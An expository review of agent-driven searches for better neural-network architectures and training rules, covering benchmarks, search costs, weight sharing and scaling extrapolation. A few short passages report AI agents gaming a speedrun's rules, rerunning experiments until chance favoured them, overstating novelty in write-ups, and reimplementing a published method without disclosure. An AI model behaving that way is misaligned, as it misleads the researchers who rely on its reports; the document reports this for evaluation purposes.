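In 2026 Andrej Karpathy published autoresearch, a version small enough for one GPU. The agent edits a single file, trains for five minutes, and reads the validation loss in bits per byte (BPB), a measure of how well the model predicts text. It keeps the edit if the BPB fell and otherwise undoes it. Five-minute runs allow about 100 experiments a night. Most of the improvements Karpathy reported were routine tuning, and Chen and colleagues count two of the improvements as architectural changes. As in any test with fixed time, programs that happen to suit the chip also score better.

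In *AutoResearch-RL*, Jain, Yadav and Kotian (2026) aim to train the agent as well. After each experiment, reinforcement learning adjusts the agent's weights to make successful kinds of edit more likely. A separate module extrapolates the loss curve every 30 seconds and stops runs that look hopeless. Jain et al. report 2.681 BPB after about 100 experiments, compared with 2.734 for an agent without reinforcement learning, 2.791 for random search and 2.847 for the starting program.

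These results are weak evidence. The agent without reinforcement learning was a different language model, GPT-4o, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training. The trained agent was Claude Sonnet 4, and it is unclear how anyone outside Anthropic could have adjusted its weights, which the company has not released. The BPB values are strangely high for this task. *RL Training for LLM Agents on Live Task Improvement Loops*, by an independent researcher, reports about 1.025 on Karpathy's benchmark with a trained agent based on an open model with 14 billion weights. Eight hours of five-minute runs allow 96 experiments without early stopping, so the 101 experiments that Jain and colleagues report hardly fit their claim that early stopping raised the number by 35%.

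Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist*, searched for learning rules with a system called POISE. It starts from GRPO, a common rule for teaching language models to reason, which samples several answers to each problem and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. POISE proposes variants of this rule, drawing on published work and on an archive of earlier results with written reflections on why each variant did well or badly. All variants trained the same 1.5-billion-weight model on the same 5,000 mathematics problems. The best of 63 variants changes how strongly rare correct answers count, and it raised a weighted average over six mathematics tests from 47.8 to 52.5.

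Most of that gain comes from the 2025 AIME, a 30-problem competition, where the model solved 13 problems within 32 attempts, up from 8. With the weight Xia and colleagues gave this test, the five additional problems add 3.3 points to the average. The search also used this average to choose among variants, so the winner's score probably includes some luck.

### Auto-Research Arena

The Auto-Research Arena of Chen and colleagues provides better evidence, because it fixes the quality of the model and counts resources. It uses Karpathy's testbed with a new objective:

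$$\min_{p} \; \text{Target}(p) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{BPB}(p) < 1.05, \quad \text{Resources}(p) \le \text{limits}.$$

Here *p* is a complete training program. Agents run a separate search for each of nine possible targets, including the number of training tokens, the number of weights, and the operations per token. Each search gets 100 experiments, one of which runs the unmodified reference program. Runs that crash after the GPU has started work count toward the 100. Each experiment trains one network with one seed for up to ten minutes on a single A100 GPU.

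The token track measures sample efficiency fairly directly. A program's score is the number of tokens it has read, including repeats, when a check run every 30 seconds first finds its BPB below 1.05. The program may use no more than the reference's 50.3 million weights, 44 GiB of memory, and 239.1 million operations per token. Without these limits, an agent could reach the threshold with fewer tokens just by choosing a larger network.

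| Search method | Language model | Tokens to 1.05 BPB | Data multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference program) | None | 399 million | 1 |
| TPE, preset hyperparameters | None | 388 million | 1.03 |
| AutoScientists | GPT-6 Astra | 311 million | 1.28 |
| GEAR | GPT-6 Astra | 160 million | 2.50 |
| Sequential Search | Claude Opus 5 | 152 million | 2.62 |

TPE, an older statistical method, can only set hyperparameters on a preset list, such as the learning rate. It saved 11 million tokens, fewer than the reference program processes between two checks. The agents saved much more, which suggests that the useful changes lay outside that list, although the list was made for Karpathy's original task of lowering the loss.

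Because the best program isn't allowed to use more operations per token than the reference, its data multiplier of 2.6 is also a compute multiplier of at least 2.6. The operation count leaves out the optimizer, but the optimizer can't use very many operations in a ten-minute run. The experiment was tiny, with a reference run of about 10¹⁷ operations, a thousandth of the largest budget in the first phase of *ArchSpace*. Both programs read fewer than the 631 million tokens available, so the saving in tokens read may well be a saving in distinct text too.

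Sequential Search is the simplest of the agent methods. It maintains one program, tries one change at a time, and keeps the change if the target improves. One agent proposes each change, another writes the code, and a third reviews the outcome. Across all nine tracks it came second with both language models, ahead of several systems with larger teams of agents or evolving populations of programs, which suggests that more elaborate organisation did not help much.

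The agents' search was far more efficient than the one that produced Primer, which tested roughly 25,000 candidates. However, the agents could build on Primer, because their language models were trained long after it came out and the reference program already uses Primer's squared ReLU.

### What saved the tokens

Chen and colleagues trace two ideas in a later design back to the token searches. One is a lower weight decay, which is ordinary tuning. For the other, the agents replaced the MLP (the pair of weight layers that follows attention in each Transformer block) with two independent MLPs of half the width. This keeps the number of weights and operations about the same but makes the network deeper, because the second MLP can build on the output of the first.

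The winning programs combine many changes, and nobody removed them one at a time, so it is unknown how much each contributed. The token track also sets no limit on the number of weight updates. The reference program processes about 524,000 tokens per update. A program that updates more often can learn more from the same text, up to a point, but it uses the chip less efficiently. The 2.6-fold saving therefore comes from the whole learner, including its training rule, and the architecture's share could be small.

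### A Transformer with one block

The reference program has eight blocks, each with its own weights. On the track for the fewest weights, agents found a version that stores one block and applies it eight times:

$$u = h + \alpha_\ell\,\text{Attn}(h), \qquad h \leftarrow u + \beta_\ell\,\text{MLP}(u), \qquad \ell = 0, \dots, 7.$$

The vector *h* represents a token, and *ℓ* is the number of the pass. The attention layer and the MLP have the same weights on every pass. Only the learned numbers α and β differ between passes, and they set how much each pass changes *h*. Researchers call this design a looped Transformer.

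The network's inductive bias resembles that of convolution, except that the network reuses weights at every depth instead of at every position. This reduces the number of weights but not the number of operations, because each token still passes through eight blocks. The track did not measure whether the network also needs fewer training tokens.

The version with one block came from a search that allowed a BPB of up to 2.0, far worse than the reference's. With the usual limit of 1.05, the smallest program on this track had 13.2 million weights, about a quarter of the reference's 50.3 million. The limit therefore affects which biases a search finds. When Chen and colleagues relaxed it from 1.05 to 2.0 in searches of 30 experiments, the program found by Sequential Search shrank from 18.9 million weights to 0.7 million.

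Looped Transformers are an established idea. In June 2026, other researchers showed that these networks work better when the size of each update depends on the number of passes. The agents' version instead learns a separate size for each pass. Combining looping with a learned size for each pass may be new, but Transformers with learned gains on each layer had existed for years.

### Longer training runs

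Chen and colleagues retrained six of the winning programs from scratch for an hour, without further changes. The table compares the resources each had used after 30 minutes with what the reference needed to reach the same quality.

| Target of the search | Method | Saving at 30 minutes | BPB at 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | GEAR | 43% | 0.9478 |
| Tokens | Sequential Search | 34% | 0.9765 |
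| Training time | AutoScientists | 35% | 0.9647 |
| Training time | Sequential Search | 29% | 0.9662 |
| Weight updates | AutoScientists | 30% | 0.9409 |
| Weight updates | Sequential Search | 40% | 0.9365 |
| None (reference program) | None | 0 | 0.9295 |

All six were ahead at 30 minutes and behind at 60. The program with the 43% saving had processed 1.00 billion tokens at 30 minutes, and the reference needed 1.77 billion to match it, a data multiplier of 1.8. In the ten-minute searches, GEAR's best programs for this target had multipliers of 2.4 and 2.5, so the advantage had shrunk well before the reference caught up at about 51 minutes.

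The reruns kept the learning-rate schedules that the searches had fitted to short runs, so they do not show whether the architectures themselves had stopped helping. Retraining each program with a schedule tuned for an hour-long run would answer that question.

In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues collected the ideas from all the tracks into a library and had an agent use it to search for the design with the lowest BPB after an hour of training. With the same amount of training data, the resulting design lowered the training loss from 2.675 to 2.544. With the same compute, the reduction was smaller, from 2.617 to 2.544, because the new design uses more operations per token. BPB on held-out text fell from 0.9295 to 0.9112 with the same number of weights.

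None of the 56 valid candidates in the first round beat the reference, but 203 of all 305 did, so the gain does not depend on one lucky run. Most of the improvement came from sharing one table of token-dependent values between layers, redistributing MLP width across the layers, and adding the token values only in the first and last two layers. The two half-width MLPs from the token track lowered BPB only from 0.911221 to 0.911213, too small a difference to be meaningful with one run each. Using the same MLP twice was worse than the reference.

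The comparison still somewhat favors the new design, which benefited from about 300 trials while the reference stayed fixed. A few of the adopted changes, such as the lower weight decay and a different learning-rate schedule, might have improved the reference too.

### A team of sixteen agents

*Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem as ASI-Arch with newer agents and far fewer experiments. The team consisted of 16 copies of GPT-6 Astra, each with a profile describing a different scientific background, such as Bayesian filtering or streaming algorithms. In each of the team's 80 turns, one agent proposed an architecture, two reviewers checked the proposal, and another agent implemented it if they approved. Each agent kept private notes, but all could see the results.

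After every agent has had one turn, the program gives the next turn to the agent *i* with the highest score

$$A_i = \bar r_i + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log \sum_k N_k}{N_i}}.$$

The average reward *r̄ᵢ* reflects how far the agent's proposals have improved on the best architecture known at the time. *Nᵢ* is the number of turns the agent has had, with older turns counting less. The constant *c* sets how strongly the rule favours agents that have had few turns, and so controls the balance between exploration and exploitation.

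The search used networks with 150 million weights and started from Gated DeltaNet-2, a recent hand-designed architecture. Its memory is a matrix, and what a token reads from it depends on the token's query. The team's best design adds a second memory, a single vector that contributes the same information whatever the query. This builds in the assumption that some information about the context is useful to every token. In networks with 1.3 billion weights, the new design beat Gated DeltaNet-2 at text prediction, common-sense reasoning and fact retrieval from long texts.

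All the architectures trained with the same amount of compute, so designs that used more compute per token trained on fewer tokens. The comparison is therefore a good test of compute efficiency, and the gain persisted in models nine times as large, but Liu and colleagues did not report it as a multiplier. They also found that the search stopped improving early without the scientific profiles, and that the gains carried over less reliably to other tests when designs were judged only on language-modelling loss. Such searches are expensive to repeat, so chance may explain part of the differences between teams.

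### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun offers a comparison with human researchers. Contestants train a language model with about 124 million weights to a fixed loss on eight H100 GPUs as fast as they can, and every record comes with its code. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. Nearly all of the speedup came from using fewer arithmetic operations. Faster code contributed a factor of about 1.1, by a rough estimate.

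Four of the records credit an AI agent together with a person. The agents changed how GPUs share the work, merged several steps of the loss calculation into one, improved memory access, and adjusted the learning rate and the length of training texts. One agent noticed that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months. None of these improvements is a deep new idea.

The best example of a deep idea in the speedrun is the optimizer Muon, which a person introduced in October 2024. According to *an apple picking model for ai r and d*, it cut the training time by 21%, from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. But most human records rest on shallow ideas too, so the four agent records are weak evidence about whether agents have fewer deep ideas than people. The list also does not show how many agents tried and failed, or how much guidance the successful ones received.

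Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) documents a much larger attempt, including its failures. The agents worked on a track where contestants try to reach the target loss in the fewest steps and may change the optimizer and related settings but not the architecture. Over two weeks, agents running on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 made about 10,000 training runs, using 14,000 GPU-hours. The Claude agent reached the target in 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human record of 2,990.

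The winning program relies on Contra-Muon, a variant of Muon that a person had posted on the contest's public page. According to the logs, the Claude agent found this variant only because it looked at the page again after the researchers had to restart it. In a separate run, Prime Intellect required every idea to pass a novelty check, and neither agent improved on the baseline.

The failure may be due to poor testing as well as poor ideas. In other runs, the agents sometimes gave up on a new optimizer without tuning its learning rate, or stopped training before the learning rate had come down. Both mistakes make an unfamiliar method look worse than it is. The agents also kept adding components and rarely tried removing any. A round of removals and retuning lowered the record by about 20 steps.

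*fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a similar contest in which a network must reach 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10 as quickly as possible. As the title indicates, Claude Fable 5 was best at both the task and exploiting its rules, so people still have to check how an agent achieved its speedup.

### Discovery or retrieval

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 tried to invent a better way to train a language model after pretraining. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours. Epoch AI measured their methods against SDPO, which *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduced after the two models' training data ended. The models also had no internet access, so they could not retrieve the answer. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model learns only whether an attempt succeeded. SDPO also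 uses written feedback, such as error messages, to work out which parts of the attempt to change.

Neither agent found a method comparable to SDPO. Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it slowed training. At equal training time, and excluding the gain that came from repeated runs, it achieved 15%. It also seems to copy earlier methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both agents reran nearly identical experiments until one scored better by chance, and they overstated in their write-ups how new and useful their methods were.

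GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which came out later, also failed to match SDPO, although they had probably seen the paper in training. Astra got the best score of any agent by partly reimplementing SDPO, without mentioning it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and gave up after several failed experiments. The agents' failure to match SDPO therefore partly reflects difficulty implementing an idea, not just difficulty coming up with one.

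Agents do better when the problem is well defined and a separate agent writes the code. Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested how well models choose experiments and interpret the results on eight unpublished research tasks. A fixed coding agent implemented every experiment, so only the choices differed. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best human expert's score with 2.3 times less compute for experiments (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). This multiplier measures the efficiency of the search, not of the learners it finds, and doesn't cover the choice of problem. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two cases in which agents received the central question of an unpublished paper, six days, and thousands of dollars of compute. The agents completed all the engineering, but the papers' own authors rejected both results.

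So far the evidence suggests that the agents mostly retrieve, combine and tune existing ideas. The strongest evidence is that the optimizer agents made progress when they had access to other people's ideas, but none when they had to come up with their own. The looped Transformer and the new memory in linear attention are more than copies, but both stay close to known designs.

Human progress also relies heavily on retrieval. In the speedrun, techniques imported directly from papers or software libraries account for a factor of 6.7, adapted ones for 3.0, and ideas invented there for 1.6, or about 14% of the total on a logarithmic scale. Whether a bias is retrieved or new hardly affects how much data the next learner needs, but the ability to invent new ones affects how long agents can keep finding savings after they have tried the published ideas.

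A more informative experiment would have the same agent run two searches with equal compute, one with access to recent papers and code and one without. The difference would measure the value of looking things up. Removing the changes in a winning program one at a time would show whether the efficiency gain comes from the familiar parts or the unfamiliar ones. *InnoGym*, a benchmark of 18 tasks, scores the gain in performance separately from how much the method differs from earlier ones, so a well-tuned copy of an existing method can score high on performance but not on novelty.

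Tests based on publication dates, like Epoch AI's, give the clearest answer but work only for a short time. SDPO was published in January 2026, and by that autumn the newest models' training data already included it. Each new generation of models therefore needs a test based on work that is not in its training data.

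## What a search costs and whether its results hold at scale

The agents in the previous section could run 100 experiments per search because each experiment lasted ten minutes at most. Searches are practical only because they judge candidates on proxy tasks, which are small training runs that stand in for larger ones. A proxy that uses less compute lets a search test more candidates, but its scores predict less reliably how those candidates would do in full-size training.

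Outsiders can easily overlook a search's use of small proxy models. An influential estimate of the energy used by the Evolved Transformer search assumed that the search had trained full-size models. According to *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021), it had trained small ones, in Google's unusually efficient data centres, and the emissions were 88 times lower than estimated. The search ran on 200 TPU chips for about a week and used 2.9 × 10²¹ operations, about 1% of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

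### From 800 GPUs to one

*Efficient Evaluation Methods for Neural Architecture Search* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2023) classifies search methods by how many networks they train. They range from training every candidate, as Zoph and Le did in the first search driven by reinforcement learning, to training none.

| Search | How it judges candidates | Reported cost | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le's first search | Trains each one | 800 GPUs for 28 days | 537,600 |
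| NASNet | Trains each one | 450 GPUs for 3 to 4 days | 32,400 to 43,200 |
| ENAS | Trains one large network that contains them all | 1 GPU for less than 16 hours | Under 16 |
| Training-free scores | Tests each one untrained | Under 5 seconds per candidate | About 1.4 per 1,000 candidates |

The biggest drop in search compute came with ENAS. *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (Pham, Guan and colleagues, 2018) reports that ENAS used less than a thousandth of the compute of NASNet's search. Earlier searches trained each candidate for hours, measured its accuracy, and then threw its weights away, whereas ENAS reuses the weights in other candidates. On CIFAR-10, its best network had an error of 2.89%, compared with 2.65% for NASNet.

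The 81 small networks from the first section have four layers, with three possible operations in each layer. Weight sharing combines all 12 components into one large network, the supernet, which stores one set of weights for each component that needs them. A candidate is a path through the supernet with one component per layer. Each component belongs to 27 of the 81 candidates, so a training step for one candidate also changes the weights of up to 64 others. If the supernet trains for 300 epochs, each component gets about as many updates as in 100 epochs of ordinary training, so the search takes 300 epochs instead of the 8,100 needed to train every candidate separately.

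ENAS alternates between two phases. In the first, it goes through the training images once. For each batch, a controller proposes a candidate network, and ENAS updates only the weights on that candidate's path. In the second, it freezes the weights and trains the controller to propose candidates that do well on batches of validation images. At the end, the controller proposes several candidates, and ENAS scores each on a single validation batch and retrains only the best from scratch. This last choice is partly luck, because with 128 images in a batch, the measured accuracy of a network with a true accuracy of 90% has a standard error of about 2.7 percentage points.

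Gradient-based methods such as DARTS also need little compute, but Song and colleagues attribute this to weight sharing. They argue that all search strategies need about the same amount of compute if they evaluate candidates in the same way. *Memory-Efficient Differentiable Transformer Architecture Search* (2021) puts one run of its gradient-based search at $1,250, compared with up to $150,000 for the Evolved Transformer search, which trained its candidates separately. The network found by the gradient-based search was slightly better than the Evolved Transformer in three of four comparisons.

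### Why shared weights misrank candidates

Shared weights are a compromise between the candidates that use them. Suppose three networks share a single weight *w*. Two of them each have a loss of 2.2 + 0.1(*w* − 1)², and the third has a loss of 2.0 + 0.1(*w* − 4)². Trained separately, the third network is the best, with a loss of 2.0 against 2.2 for the others. Training all three together sets *w* to 2, which minimizes their total loss. The two similar networks then have a loss of 2.3 and the third has 2.4, so the search rejects the best network because its optimal weight differs from the majority's.

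Researchers often measure such ranking errors with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. *FairNAS* (2019) reports that most weight-sharing methods of the time scored very badly. Even a slower method that trained candidates separately, but not to the end, averaged only 0.474. If there are no ties, that means it ordered 74% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. *Deeper Insights into Weight Sharing in Neural Architecture Search* (2020) compared the rankings of 64 candidates from repeated training of the same supernet. Agreement between the rankings varied a lot from one epoch to the next, so the winner can depend on when the search stops.

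Weight sharing does not always fail this way. *Agentic neural architecture search for clinical prediction from electronic health records* (2026) tested 150 Transformers per task on hospital records, both inside a supernet and after separate training. The supernet roughly preserved their ranking, more closely on some tasks than on others. Because the candidates were all Transformers, they probably needed more similar weights than networks that mix convolutions with pooling do.

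Training-free scores take even less compute. A program typically passes one batch of examples through an untrained network and measures how the outputs or gradients behave. White and colleagues note that counting a network's weights or operations works about as well as the leading scores. *CoRA-NAS* (2026) similarly concludes that no single score reliably beats these counts both in search spaces that vary the wiring and in those that vary the size. One popular score, Synflow, is little more than a smooth count of weights.

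Ranking networks by their number of weights can work when a search space contains networks of different sizes, because larger networks tend to be more accurate. But it is nearly useless for finding a learner that needs less data at a fixed size. For example, the Auto-Research Arena's token track caps the number of weights, so a search guided by a score that mostly reflects that number could not have found the 2.6-fold saving.

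### When a search pays for itself

Let *S* be the cost of the search and *C* the cost of one training run with the old learner. If the new learner saves a fraction *s* of that cost and people use it for *n* runs, the search pays for itself when

$$nCs > S.$$

A compute multiplier of *k* corresponds to *s* = 1 − 1/*k*. If the search tests *m* candidates, each with a proxy run that uses a fraction *p* of the compute of a full run, then *S* = *mpC* and the condition becomes *n* > *mp*/*s*.

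Suppose a researcher regularly trains a model that takes 10 GPU-hours. A search with 100 ten-minute experiments uses about 17 GPU-hours. If the result saves 20%, or 2 GPU-hours per run, the researcher recovers that compute after nine runs. Training all 100 candidates in full would have used 1,000 GPU-hours, which would take 500 runs to recover.

For the largest models, the first training run can save many times the compute used by the search. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, gives a figure of around 10²⁶ operations for current frontier training runs. A search that tests 1,000 candidates with 10²⁰ operations each uses 10²³. If the winner saves 10% of one frontier run, it saves 10²⁵ operations, or 100 times what the search used. Even a 0.1% saving would cover the search. But testing the same 1,000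 candidates at full scale would take 10²⁹ operations, which would take 10,000 frontier runs to recover at a 10% saving. The developer therefore has to rely on proxy runs a million times smaller than the real one, and the calculation is valid only if the saving persists at full scale.

The Primer search shows how much proxies matter in practice. So and colleagues wanted to find the design that would do best after 24 hours of training on a TPU chip. They trained each candidate for at most seven hours and dropped those that fell below the median at checkpoints. This cut the average training time to 1.1 hours and reduced the search's compute by a factor of 21. They estimate that the search took 2.14 × 10²¹ operations and that using Primer saved 1.98 × 10²², about nine times as many.

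The number of training runs needed to make up for the search depends on the baseline. The search took roughly 27,500 hours on an older type of TPU, equivalent to about 15,000 hours on the type used for the 537-million-weight comparison described earlier. In that comparison, Primer saved 11,900 hours over the original T5 Transformer, so two runs save more time than the search took. Compared with the strengthened Transformer, Primer saved 8,200 hours at the harder target but only 800 at the easier one, where it takes 19 runs to make up for the search.

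Reuse also helps offset the resources a search uses. Google used the Evolved Transformer for its chatbot Meena, and *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* estimates that this reuse saved 15 times the emissions of the search. The same calculation in environment steps gave the 342 runs for Disco57. All of these figures describe successful searches. If only one search in ten finds something useful, the savings from that search must also offset the resources used by the other nine.

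### The 22,000-fold gain

Even if a search ranks small models perfectly, the design it picks may not be the best one at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues provide evidence on how strongly savings depend on scale in a study published in November 2025 and presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026.

Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better methods cut the compute needed to train a language model of given quality by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023, halving it about every eight months. Researchers make such observational estimates by collecting the training compute, performance and release dates of published models, then fitting a formula that separates the effect of compute from that of time. The estimates do not show which inventions were responsible. Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify those inventions by experiment.

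They first ran ablations on a Transformer with 3.6 million weights. In each one, they replaced one improved part with its older version, retuned the learning rate, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Improvement | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|
| Normalising values before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
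| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of word positions | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a gated unit, instead of the older GELU | 1.17 |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | Under 1.05 |

Everything they tested, including the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer, gave a combined multiplier of 7.9. For improvements that are hard to test on small models, they took estimates from the literature. These were about 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, about 3 for better datasets, and about 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying all of these gives 76, which leaves a factor of 290 unaccounted for.

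Most of the missing factor appeared when they varied the amount of compute. They trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million weights and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million, tuned the learning rate separately for each family, and fitted a curve to the lowest loss at each amount of compute *C*:

$$L_{\text{Transformer}} = 1.9 + 86.2\,C^{-0.093}, \qquad L_{\text{LSTM}} = 1.9 + 39.7\,C^{-0.067}.$$

The 1.9 is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. The Transformer's exponent is larger, so its loss falls faster as compute grows. Setting the two losses equal shows how the compute multiplier changes with the LSTM's compute:

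$$f(C) \propto C^{\,1 - 0.067/0.093} \approx C^{\,0.28}.$$

Every tenfold increase in compute therefore makes the Transformer's advantage about 1.9 times larger. If the exponents were equal, the power of *C* would be zero and the multiplier would be the same at every scale. The multiplier is nearly constant for the later improvements to the Transformer. A version without four of them had an exponent of 0.089, so together the four shift the curve without making it much steeper.

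Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for a large training run in 2023. At that scale, switching from the LSTM to the Transformer contributes a factor of 352. What they call Chinchilla rebalancing, growing model size and training data at similar rates, contributes a factor of 3.7, and improvements that do not depend on scale contribute 2.6. The product is about 3,360, and the 22,000 is 6.5 times as large.

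### How far to trust the extrapolation

The total is very uncertain. Epoch AI points out that the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ operations, so the total depends on the curves holding over five further orders of magnitude. The two exponents differ by only 0.026. When Gundlach and colleagues changed this difference by 25% in either direction, while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. Without fixing that point, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. Their best estimate has also changed. Their ICML abstract gives 6,930, about twice the figure in the November 2026 revision.

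Poor tuning could bias the exponents more than random error in the fits does. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate with short runs, but took most of the LSTM's other settings from a 2017 paper on much smaller datasets. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but hardly anyone has done this for LSTMs. If the LSTM's settings become less suitable as it grows, its curve will look too flat and the Transformer's advantage too large.

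The factor of 3.7 for rebalancing comes from a formula instead of an experiment. It uses the original Chinchilla constants, which Besiroglu and colleagues found to be inaccurate. With the refitted constants, the same calculation gives about 2.4, which lowers the total to roughly 2,200.

Other errors could make the total too low. Gundlach and colleagues did not test datasets, and Epoch AI suspects that better data account for much of the measured progress. They also assumed a constant factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, but Forethought cites two papers that found larger gains, 7-fold at 10²² operations in one and 20-fold at 10²⁰ in the other. Both gains continue to grow with compute.

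The finding that the Transformer's advantage grows with compute is better supported than any estimated total, because it appears in the measurements described earlier and doesn't require extrapolating far beyond the runs. It also means that the measured speed of progress depends on the baseline. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models appears to become 63% more efficient each year when compared with LSTMs, but shows no yearly improvement when compared with ordinary Transformers, where the efficiency gain is a constant factor of 2.

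### Designs that only win at scale

A search on small runs would probably have found the Transformer, because on the fitted curves the LSTM is ahead only below about 10¹³ operations, which a modern GPU can perform in less than a second. But those runs would have shown an 8-fold advantage over the LSTM instead of several hundredfold. The search would have missed a design that needed slightly more compute to overtake the baseline.

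Suppose the baseline, design A, has a loss of 1.9 + 1.5*c*^(−0.07), where *c* is the training compute in units of 10¹⁸ operations. Design B has a loss of 1.9 + 1.6*c*^(−0.08). B's loss starts higher but falls faster as compute increases. The last column of the table shows the compute A would need to match B's loss, divided by the compute B used.

| Training compute | Loss of A | Loss of B | Compute multiplier of B |
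|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 3.400 | 3.500 | 0.40 |
| 10²⁰ | 2.987 | 3.007 | 0.77 |
| 10²² | 2.687 | 2.666 | 1.5 |
| 10²⁴ | 2.470 | 2.430 | 2.9 |
| 10²⁶ | 2.313 | 2.267 | 5.5 |

The curves cross at about 6 × 10²⁰ operations. A search with runs of 10¹⁸ or 10²⁰ operations would reject B, even with perfect tuning and no noise. At the frontier, B could match A's loss with 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations instead of 10²⁶. If the search used 10²³ operations in total, rejecting B would mean missing a saving nearly 800 times as large.

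Searches also make the opposite mistake and accept changes that help mainly small models. The winning Primer program had narrower token vectors and a much wider layer inside each block. So and colleagues left this change out of the version they recommend because it greatly improved models with about 35 million weights but helped larger ones less. The Arena programs that fell behind the reference in hour-long runs may be another case, although their learning-rate schedules were at least partly responsible. The same may be true of filtering training data. Forethought cites a paper which found that filtering improves small runs but that, with enough compute, it is best not to filter at all.

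Architectures' scaling curves cross often enough to matter when choosing between them. *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) compared ten architectures, including Transformers, convolutional networks and linear attention, and found that the best one can change with scale. The survey *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025) notes that some alternatives beat the ordinary Transformer at particular sizes, but none scaled as consistently. It recommends judging an architecture by how it scales rather than by its performance at one size.

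### Comparing slopes

The remedy is to train each design at several sizes and compare the fitted curves. In the example, two sizes are enough to show that B is catching up, because the gap in loss shrinks from 0.10 at 10¹⁸ operations to 0.02 at 10²⁰. Predicting where B will overtake A is harder, because an error of just 0.01 in B's measured loss at 10²⁰ can move the predicted crossing from 6 × 10²⁰ to as low as 2 × 10²⁰ or as high as 3 × 10²¹.

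*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works for language models by fitting scaling laws to models with 4 million to 34 million weights and checking them on models with up to 268 million. The result depended above all on tuning. With only 4 random combinations of settings per size, no scaling law was visible. With 64 it was recognisable, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models are hardest to tune. Only 7.9% of random settings came close to the best loss with 4 million weights, compared with 28.1% with 134 million. A new design can therefore lose to the baseline at small scale because nobody has found its best settings, even if their scaling curves do not cross.

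Lourie and colleagues then applied the method to an old dispute about whether a Transformer should normalise its values before each layer (pre-norm) or after it (post-norm). The original design used post-norm, while most later models use pre-norm, and the field took almost three years to settle the question. The team trained both designs with 4, 34 and 134 million weights. Pre-norm was easier to tune and scaled better over this range, which agrees with current practice.

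In further extrapolation, pre-norm stays ahead if both designs are assumed to approach the same loss with unlimited compute, but post-norm eventually overtakes it if each curve can level off at its own loss. The small runs are too far from where the curves level off to show which assumption is right. Lourie and colleagues therefore advise against simply picking the design with the lowest extrapolated loss, and give more weight to slopes near the measured sizes and to how easy each design is to tune.

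Comparing slopes also increases the compute a search needs. The comparison of pre-norm and post-norm took about 1,500 training runs, which together used nearly as much compute as five runs with 1 billion weights. Testing 1,000 candidates as thoroughly as pre-norm would take as much compute as about 2,100 of these larger runs, or about 2.6 × 10²³ operations at 20 tokens per weight. A university group could test only a few finalists this way, but a developer planning a run of 10²⁶ operations would need only 0.3% of that run's compute to test all 1,000. The largest models in these tests would still use almost eight orders of magnitude less compute than the final run. The developer could therefore test the best candidate once more with 10²⁴ operations, which is about four times the compute of all the small runs together but only 1% of the final run's.

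## Saving data by spending compute

A developer can train on less text without changing the architecture. A larger network of the same design reaches a given loss with fewer tokens, and training on each text several times reduces the amount of distinct text needed. Both methods use more compute. These savings are the baseline for any search that aims at data efficiency, because a new learner that halves the data needed is only a small improvement if doubling the size of the old one would do nearly the same.

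Using more compute to save data also looks more worthwhile every year. *Pre-training under infinite compute* quotes estimates that pretraining compute grows about fourfold a year, while the amount of web text grows by about 3%.

### The limit from model size alone

The scaling law for language models has one term for the number of weights *N* and one for the number of tokens *D*. For a fixed compute budget, the best split between them satisfies

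$$\frac{aA}{N^{a}} = \frac{bB}{D^{b}},$$

so the size term is *b*/*a* times the data term, and together they come to (1 + *b*/*a*)*B*/*Dᵇ*. If *N* then grows without bound, the size term vanishes. The model reaches the old loss with only *D′* tokens, where

$$\frac{B}{D'^{\,b}} = \left(1+\frac{b}{a}\right)\frac{B}{D^{b}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{D}{D'} = \left(1+\frac{b}{a}\right)^{1/b}.$$

The upper limit on the data multiplier depends only on the exponents *a* and *b*, but it is sensitive to them. It is 8.5 with the rounded exponents of Hoffmann and colleagues (*a* = 0.34, *b* = 0.28) and 7.1 with the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues (*a* = 0.3478, *b* = 0.3658). *Olmo Hybrid* set both exponents to 0.22, which would give a limit of 23.

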